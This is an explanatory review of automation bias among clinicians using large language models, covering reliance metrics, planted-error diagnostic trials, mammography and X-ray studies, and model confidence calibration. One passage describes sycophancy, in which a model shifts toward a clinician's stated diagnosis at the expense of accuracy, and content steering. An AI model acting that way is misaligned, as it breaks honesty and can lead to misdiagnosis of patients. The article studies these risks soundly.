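# Automation bias in clinicians using generative AI: accepting answers too quickly and sensitivity to question wording

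## What automation bias is and where it enters a clinician's use of AI

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and so to overlook evidence that points the other way. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in people who flew with computerised cockpit aids. Researchers have since found it in clinicians who work with prescribing alerts, computer readings of heart tracings and software that rates mammograms. Clinicians now also use large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, for diagnoses, treatment advice, summaries and draft text. These AI systems are trained on text and generate answers in ordinary language. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, which makes it easy to accept too quickly. The way a clinician words a question also affects the answer they then have to judge.

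### One question, four steps

In this invented case, an emergency doctor is treating a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. His troponin, a marker of heart muscle damage, is raised, and she suspects a heart attack. She asks an LLM what dose of heparin, a drug that slows clotting, to give an 80 kg man with a heart attack, and adds his age, the pain and the troponin. Within seconds, it gives her a dose, a schedule of blood tests and a paragraph on why early treatment helps. She checks the dose against the hospital guideline, finds that it matches and orders the drug. The nurse's notes, which she has not reread, show that his blood pressure is 30 mmHg lower in the left arm than in the right. With this kind of pain, that difference suggests aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Heparin can make bleeding from such a tear fatal.

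Something went wrong at each of four steps: the wording of the question, the answer, the checking and the decision. The doctor asked for a dose when it was still unclear what the man had, and she left out the blood pressures. The answer was based on her diagnosis and did not mention dissection. (An answer can also contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources, though this one did not.) She checked the dose, which was correct and easy to look up, but not the diagnosis on which it depended. She then treated the man based on that diagnosis.

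Ordering the heparin was a commission error because she acted on wrong advice from an automated system. Failing to order a scan of the aorta was an omission error because she missed a problem that the system had not flagged. Both errors can happen within a minute with the same patient, but they call for different defences. A doctor can check a recommendation she sees on the screen, but to catch an omission she has to think of what the system left out.

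Part of the doctor's error was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives. Doctors did this long before they had computers. She had done it before she typed anything, and the LLM mostly failed to correct her mistake. It would be a purer example of automation bias if she had suspected dissection first and dropped the idea because a confident answer named a heart attack. Anchoring is a related error in which the doctor keeps looking but stays too close to the first answer or figure she saw. If an X-ray an hour later showed a widened aorta and she moved dissection only from "hardly possible" to "unlikely", she would be anchored, whether the first idea had come from her or from the model.

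A framing effect is a change in the model's answer caused by rewording a question without changing the facts. If the doctor had sent the same findings but asked "What could explain this?", and dissection had appeared high on the list, the difference between the two answers would be a framing effect. The missing blood pressures are not an example of framing, because without them the model had fewer facts to work with.

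Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. It can affect the answer when a clinician writes that she is confident of a heart attack and asks whether the model agrees. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, traces sycophancy partly to training on human feedback, because people tend to rate answers that fit their expectations above more accurate ones, and the training can pass that preference on to the model. A model may also repeat the clinician's own diagnoses as if it had reached them independently, which researchers call content steering.

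### Measuring reliance

The goal for clinicians is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who ignored every LLM would avoid automation bias but lose the good advice too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. It separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, because people can distrust a system and still follow it. The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy doesn't show whether a person could tell good advice from bad or merely happened to agree with a good system.

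Schemmer and colleagues proposed two fractions in 2023 to close that gap, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Both fractions use only cases in which the person's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

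Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

Here are invented results for Doctor A, who writes down an answer to each of 100 cases, sees the AI's advice and then answers again.

| Doctor A's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
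| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All cases | | 100 | 83 | 17 |

Doctor A's first answers were right in 70 cases and the final answers in 83, so the AI seems to have helped a good deal. RAIR is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. RSR is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, which means that when the AI contradicted a right answer, Doctor A gave it up seven times out of ten. The gain in accuracy hides this because the AI was right in 85 cases, so following it usually led to the right answer. Copying the AI every time would have scored two more than Doctor A did. Accepting all of its good advice and rejecting all of the bad would have scored 95.

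If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the arithmetic reduces to one line:

Change in accuracy = RAIR × (share of cases first wrong, AI right) − (1 − RSR) × (share of cases first right, AI wrong)

For Doctor A that is 0.8 × 25 − 0.7 × 10, a gain of 13 points. Doctor B is a sceptic with the same first answers, an RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 100%. Doctor B gains 10 points and ends at 80, so Doctor A looks like the better user of AI on accuracy alone.

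Both doctors then face a kind of question on which the AI is much weaker. Of 100 cases, the AI is now right in 15 where the doctors' first answer was wrong, and wrong in 30 where their first answer was right. The AI and the doctors are both right in 40 cases and both wrong in 15. If their habits don't change, Doctor A falls to 61 correct answers, well below the 70 that either doctor would have scored alone, and Doctor B reaches 76. A trial that reports only average accuracy with a good model cannot show how differently these two doctors would perform with a bad one.

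The two fractions can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation. People accepted more advice, whether it was good or bad. The intervals are wide, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a designer who measured only RAIR would have seen an improvement and missed the increased acceptance of bad advice.

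RAIR and RSR can be calculated only when the person's first answer is recorded. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded one, but a busy doctor typing a question normally does not. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, so most of what researchers know about these measures comes from people with no training in the task. Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the model both start out wrong, such as the heparin case, where the doctor and the model both started with heart attack as the diagnosis. A sycophantic model would produce more of these cases by giving up a right answer to agree with a wrong doctor, and RSR would not measure that harm.

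### What researchers knew before generative AI

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots using airline-type cockpits and defined automation bias by its cause, which is that people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of actively looking for information. The clearest numbers come from a companion experiment that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Its users knew that it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate.

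The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while the unaided group missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them, and only one participant followed none. This is the same pattern as Doctor A's, found in a laboratory decades before LLMs. Too much faith in the aid can't explain it, at least not faith the students would admit to, because they guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when the true figure was 94%.

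Attention may be part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, compared automation bias with complacency, a failure to monitor the machine. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Clinicians on a hospital ward at night would be working under these conditions.

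*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on the problem in medicine. The review screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, with a focus on clinical decision support, the software that offers reminders, alerts and suggestions inside medical systems. Most of the research found that such software improved performance overall, but it can also introduce new errors, which the review warns often go unrecognised. The bias varied with the user's experience of the task, trust and confidence, workload, task complexity and time pressure. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

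*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, making clinicians worse at noticing the failures that remain. The paper also describes people who opened the information that proved the software wrong without taking it in, and still made the error. A log of what a clinician clicked on is therefore weak evidence that the clinician checked anything.

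*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most quoted experiment with doctors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

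| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader got between two and three of the 12 misleading cases right, and a very experienced one between five and six, so even the best group was wrong more often than not. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the left-hand column, so the gap between the columns may reflect both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. The RSR also cannot be calculated without a first reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the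 error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the result. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to automation bias, but it cannot reliably show how often the bias occurs in a screening clinic.

Sánchez also describes a study of omission errors in the same field. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, this one tested readers without AI, but the group was very small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set.

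*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine vignettes (written patient cases) about acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with an explanation and 231 to see them without one.

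A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, the gain and loss would cancel out if the biased model supplied a little over a quarter of the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the bias, but clinicians did not recover the lost accuracy.

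It is not clear that automation bias is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. The bias may partly reflect how people take advice when they are unsure.

### What changes with a large language model

The older systems had narrow inputs and outputs. A mammography program receives an image and returns a category, and the radiologist cannot change the result by rewording a question. With an LLM, the clinician writes the question in free text, and the answer can change depending on what they include, what they ask for and whether they mention a suspicion.

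According to Okumura, LLM advice also differs from conventional automated advice in two ways. Its fluent explanations make it more credible, and it covers many fields in one consistent voice, so users have few means of judging it outside their own field. Azra Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, similarly complains in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) that older reference tools left retrieval and synthesis to the doctor, while the new tool is "a confident oracle".

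Checking an LLM's answer probably also takes more effort than checking the output of older systems. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. When an LLM offers a diagnosis with reasons, Sánchez argues, checking it takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch, which is the work the clinician hoped to avoid. This would explain why the doctor in the heparin case checked the dose. Sánchez presents both this argument and the concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely than it was with older systems as hypotheses. There is stronger evidence that LLMs can mislead physicians. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with access to flawed LLM suggestions scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues with accurate ones.

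In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 81% of 1,692 US physicians said they use AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3 over the same period. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. These figures are self-reported. They also cover AI of every kind, so the share who put clinical questions to an LLM must be lower than 81%.

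Usage records from a single product show clinicians' exchanges with AI more directly. OpenEvidence is an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions and cites sources. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, a study published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 analysed 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians had asked the platform between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. Monthly users passed 703,000, and 90% of them returned from one month to the next. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, which did not measure whether the answers were correct.

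Treatment accounted for 33.1% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. Most published evaluations of these tools have tested diagnosis or exam questions, so there is least evidence on treatment advice, which clinicians ask for most. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Consulting a reference is reasonable in that situation, but a senior cardiologist asking about skin disease is in roughly the same position as Dratsch's inexperienced readers, who followed the wrong suggestion most often.

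## What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

The trial by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* is the most direct test of how physicians handle wrong advice from an LLM.

### A trial with planted errors

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, who took part between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could use ordinary reference sources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers offered unmodified recommendations to half of the physicians, chosen at random, and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. Reading the recommendations was optional,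 and NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group read them.

Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse as the day went on, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system attacks the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), an incurable disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The supporting evidence included an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, which the physicians had never been given. A physician could have caught the error by asking how ALS would explain the antibodies, or by looking for the electromyogram.

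The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for every part, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could still score well on the rest. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

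| Average per case | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

Both adjusted differences are larger than the raw ones, probably because a raw average ignores which cases each group answered. Cases vary in difficulty, and physicians working under a time limit may not finish all six. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each case and each physician's overall performance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used such a model for an earlier trial with nearly the same scoring.

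An invented example shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose physicians with sound advice score 95 on easy cases and 65 on hard ones, and flawed advice lowers both scores by 14 points. If half of the answers from the group with sound advice are to easy cases, that group averages 80. If 58% of the answers from the group with flawed advice are to easy cases, that group averages 68.4. The raw difference is then 11.6 points rather than 14, because the group with flawed advice answered a larger share of easy cases. If everyone in the real trial had finished all six cases, a model that made only these two adjustments would have given roughly the raw difference. So either the groups finished different mixes of cases, or the model also adjusted for something else, such as the physicians' experience.

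The averages also understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If that advice helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the other three cases and was twice as large there, at about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the top diagnosis. In those cases, physicians who would otherwise have been right nine times in ten were right a little more than half the time. The loss was presumably larger still among those who read the wrong recommendation.

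### What the trial leaves open

No group in the trial worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

A separate trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did have a group without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the 58 physicians who completed the study scored 71.4% on average with an LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources only. That 42.6% cannot serve as a baseline for Qazi and colleagues' trial, where physicians scored 73.3% with advice that had errors in half the cases, so the two scores do not show that such advice is better than none. The 71.4% with an ordinary LLM was 13.5 points below the score of physicians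 given unmodified advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial, so the cases, the physicians or the way the advice reached them must have differed.

The 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians, and we can't tell how much it helped because the study also had no untrained group.

Errors in half the cases are also unrealistically frequent, as they were in the mammography experiment, and it is hard to tell which way this distorts the result. A physician who spots one bad recommendation may grow suspicious of the next, in which case the trial would underestimate how readily physicians accept a rare error. However, the researchers chose the errors, and a model's own mistakes may fall more often on obscure cases, where physicians are less likely to be right even without AI and wrong advice would therefore lower their accuracy less. A later trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation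 Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the bias.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu pointed out that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians too. In their view, the right response to an AI's advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the physician and whether the two make different errors.

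Physicians lose about as much accuracy to wrong advice when it is labeled as a human expert's as when it is labeled as an AI's. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found this pattern when they showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all of the suggestions, but the study attributed them to an AI system in one condition and to an experienced radiologist in the other. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

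Physicians differed a great deal in how they responded to wrong advice. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 28% of the radiologists. Another 17% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they relied on it just as much.

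However, a later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that when all of the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate if they thought it came from an AI. The label can therefore matter, at least when there are no errors to put people off the advice.

Even if the drop in Qazi and colleagues' trial reflects how physicians take advice in general, it is just as serious. A model also differs from a colleague in ways the X-ray experiment could not capture. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software may offer its answer first. A popular model can also repeat the same mistake for thousands of clinicians, whereas a colleague's blind spot affects the patients of one department. A second doctor who checks with the same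 model has not given an independent opinion.

### Relative accuracy and different errors

The rest of the reply concerns when a physician should defer. Its two conditions combine to give four zones of interaction. The table shows these zones for a hypothetical clinician who gets 70 of 100 cases right alone. The AI gets either 85 or 50 right, and its errors are either unrelated to the clinician's or overlap with them as much as possible. Each percentage is the share of cases in which at least one of the two is right, which is the highest accuracy the pair could reach by always picking the better answer.

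| | Errors unrelated | Errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate (85%) | 95.5%. Start from the AI's answer and treat disagreement as a reason to look again. | 85%. Follow the AI, because the clinician's own answer never rescues a case. |
| Clinician more accurate (70%, AI 50%) | 85%. Keep one's own answer as the default and use the AI to look for missed diagnoses. | 70%. Work without the AI, which has nothing to add. |

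Accepting nearly all of the AI's advice is close to the best policy in the top-right zone but harmful throughout the bottom row. A researcher who counts accepted errors without checking which zone the physicians were in could therefore mistake a reasonable policy for a bias.

Both rows of the table occur in practice. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope*, a study of patients who had fainted, GPT-4o included the final diagnosis in its list for 75.9% of cases and physicians for 48.6%. The model listed four diagnoses on average and the physicians one and a half, so some of that lead comes from the longer list. But Morton's *Physicians superior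 to LLMs in interpreting PET imaging* reports that four physicians located tumours on PET images of patients with oesophageal cancer far more accurately than GPT-5 and five other LLMs.

However, clinicians rarely know which zone a question falls in, and small changes in the set-up can move it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study of chest imaging by Song and colleagues. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when it received the images themselves. The zone also depends on the person asking. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that more experienced readers gained less from an LLM's help with brain MRI scans.

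Average accuracy is also only a starting point for judging a particular recommendation. GPT-4o may well have deserved the benefit of the doubt from the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial, who had no particular reason to expect sabotage. But in the myasthenia case, the antibody result was in the file. Even if a good record with other patients means a recommendation should be taken seriously, it is a poor reason to pass over a finding that contradicts it. The reply is persuasive about what a physician should do by default, but less persuasive as a defence of what happened in a case like this one.

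### When physicians gain little from a better model

Physicians can also do worse by deferring too little in the situation shown in the top row of the table. The best-known example is a study from late 2023, before the planted-error trial, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six vignettes and an hour to work on them. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had carefully developed.

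The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself had a median of 92%, so it could apparently outscore both groups, yet access to it made almost no difference to physicians' scores. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model, so lack of use does not explain the result.

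This result has at least two possible explanations. The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them, which would be a low RAIR in the previous section's terms. Or they may never have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers' prompt produced. The published scores can't separate these explanations, because nobody recorded what each physician thought before and after each reply. Goh and colleagues' estimate of the model's lead over the physicians without AI is also imprecise, at 16 points with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

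Later trials have found larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that these occur when physicians have had some training or when the AI is built into the way they work. One of these trials, the one in Pakistan that included a group without AI, found an adjusted gain of 27.5 points, but the LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Making physicians more suspicious of AI could widen that gap, which is the best practical argument for comparing the accuracy of physicians and the AI before trying to reduce reliance.

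### How often can the advice be wrong?

Whether consulting an AI helps on balance depends on three quantities: how much right advice adds to a clinician's accuracy, how much wrong advice takes away and how often the advice is wrong. For an error rate *p*:

Net change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × gain when the advice is right − *p* × loss when it is wrong

The break-even point is the error rate at which the net change is zero:

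Break-even error rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose a clinician gets 75% of cases right alone, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Suppose also that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the clinician than the rest. Right advice then raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, so consulting the AI helps on average only if its advice is wrong in fewer than 43% of cases (15 ÷ 35). If the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, accuracy rises by 11.5 points. If it is wrong in half of them, as in the planted-error trial, accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

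The result moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumed clinician | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician above | 15 points | 20 points | 43% |
| A sceptic, who takes up less of all advice and is much better at rejecting the bad | 7.5 points | 5 points | 60% |
| An expert who is right in 88% of cases alone, but as easily misled | 2 points | 33 points | 6% |
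| The first clinician, if each new error does three times the harm that each corrected error prevents | 15 points | 60 points (20 × 3) | 20% |

An expert who is nearly always right has little to gain from good advice and much to lose from bad advice, so a model that is wrong one time in ten would help the first clinician but harm the expert. Experts are usually harder to mislead than this example assumes, which raises their limit, but they still need a more accurate model than a novice does for it to be worth consulting on a routine question in their own field.

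Measured figures vary just as widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that did record first answers, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI could be wrong in almost three-quarters of cases before it reduced overall accuracy. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the limit would be 58%. For the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, as noted earlier, it was a little over a quarter. Because the limits vary so much and none of these systems was an LLM, no single figure can safely be applied to LLMs.

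Two models with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether they fail on the same cases as clinicians. If the AI fails only on cases that the clinician would have got wrong anyway, the clinician has no right answer to give up, and the loss from following its advice is close to zero. If it fails on a case that most physicians would have recognised without help, nearly every accepted error is a new one.

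Breaking even is also a low standard, because an overall gain can include harm to some patients. When the advice is wrong in 30% of cases, the first clinician still gains 4.5 points overall. But among the 30 in every 100 patients for whom the advice is wrong, six more are misdiagnosed.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician could in principle learn a system's error rate by noticing how patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. The AI was a fictitious system that sorted patients into two groups, so the results apply only indirectly to LLMs.

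Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 hardly sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

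| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled hardly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that a drug with no effect worked. Lay people had done much the same in an earlier version of the task. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability did not predict how differently they treated the two groups.

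The treatment rates help explain why the physicians learned so little from the outcomes. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. Following the advice therefore left physicians with little evidence that could have shown it was wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also treated about 17 patients in the other group and could have seen that those patients recovered just as often.

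Vinas and colleagues consider the possibility that following the labels was sensible under the circumstances. Medical training teaches doctors to treat established classifications as authoritative, and these physicians faced an unfamiliar disease and drug with no warning that the system was experimental. This explains their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing every outcome. Real patients also come with histories and test results, which would give doctors more grounds for doubt. But doctors learn their outcomes weeks later or not at all, so learning from mistakes may be harder than it was in the experiment.

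### Who resists wrong advice

Training in the relevant field helped a great deal in a small simulation of breast imaging. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases written with GPT-4 Turbo. Each case described the scan findings in words and included a cancer risk estimate labelled as AI-generated. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

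Residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was suitable and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the drop came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, went from 90.7% to 89.3%. When the patient had cancer, the junior residents chose correctly in 92% of cases with a suitable estimate and 48% with a wrong one.

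Residents sometimes classified a finding correctly but still followed the AI to the wrong next step. This happened in 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong and residents assigned the right BI-RADS category. A study that scored only the diagnosis would have counted those cases as successes.

The senior residents seem to have resisted wrong advice far better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, who rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The tasks may explain the difference. Dratsch's readers had to interpret an image, whereas these residents read a report that already described the image, and a trained reader could see that a low risk did not fit the description. Each group also had only ten residents, who answered online without supervision, and no group worked without an estimate.

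Song and colleagues' chest imaging study had a similar result with more realistic material. AuntMinnie reports that readers with more expertise were less likely to accept the LLM's wrong suggestions. This protection was limited, though. When the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma for a patient with a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, four of the five readers accepted it.

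## Why a fluent answer is believed: confidence, explanations and citations

Clinicians who know a field well can judge an answer by its content. When a question is unfamiliar, they are less able to do this, so they may be swayed more by how confident the answer sounds, how long it is, what reasons it gives and whether it cites sources. These features are often only loosely related to accuracy, which limits their usefulness as guides.

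### Stated confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

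ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × gap between average confidence and accuracy in the bin)

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 75% confidence to 40 answers, of which 30 (75%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points for the first group and zero for the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, or 0.06.

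In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
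| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. GPT-4o, the model in Qazi and colleagues' planted-error trial, had the worst calibration of the six. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A clinician who had learned how far to trust a model's confidence on dermatology questions could therefore trust it too much on a question about prevention. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so harder or vaguer questions may explain part of the gap between subjects.

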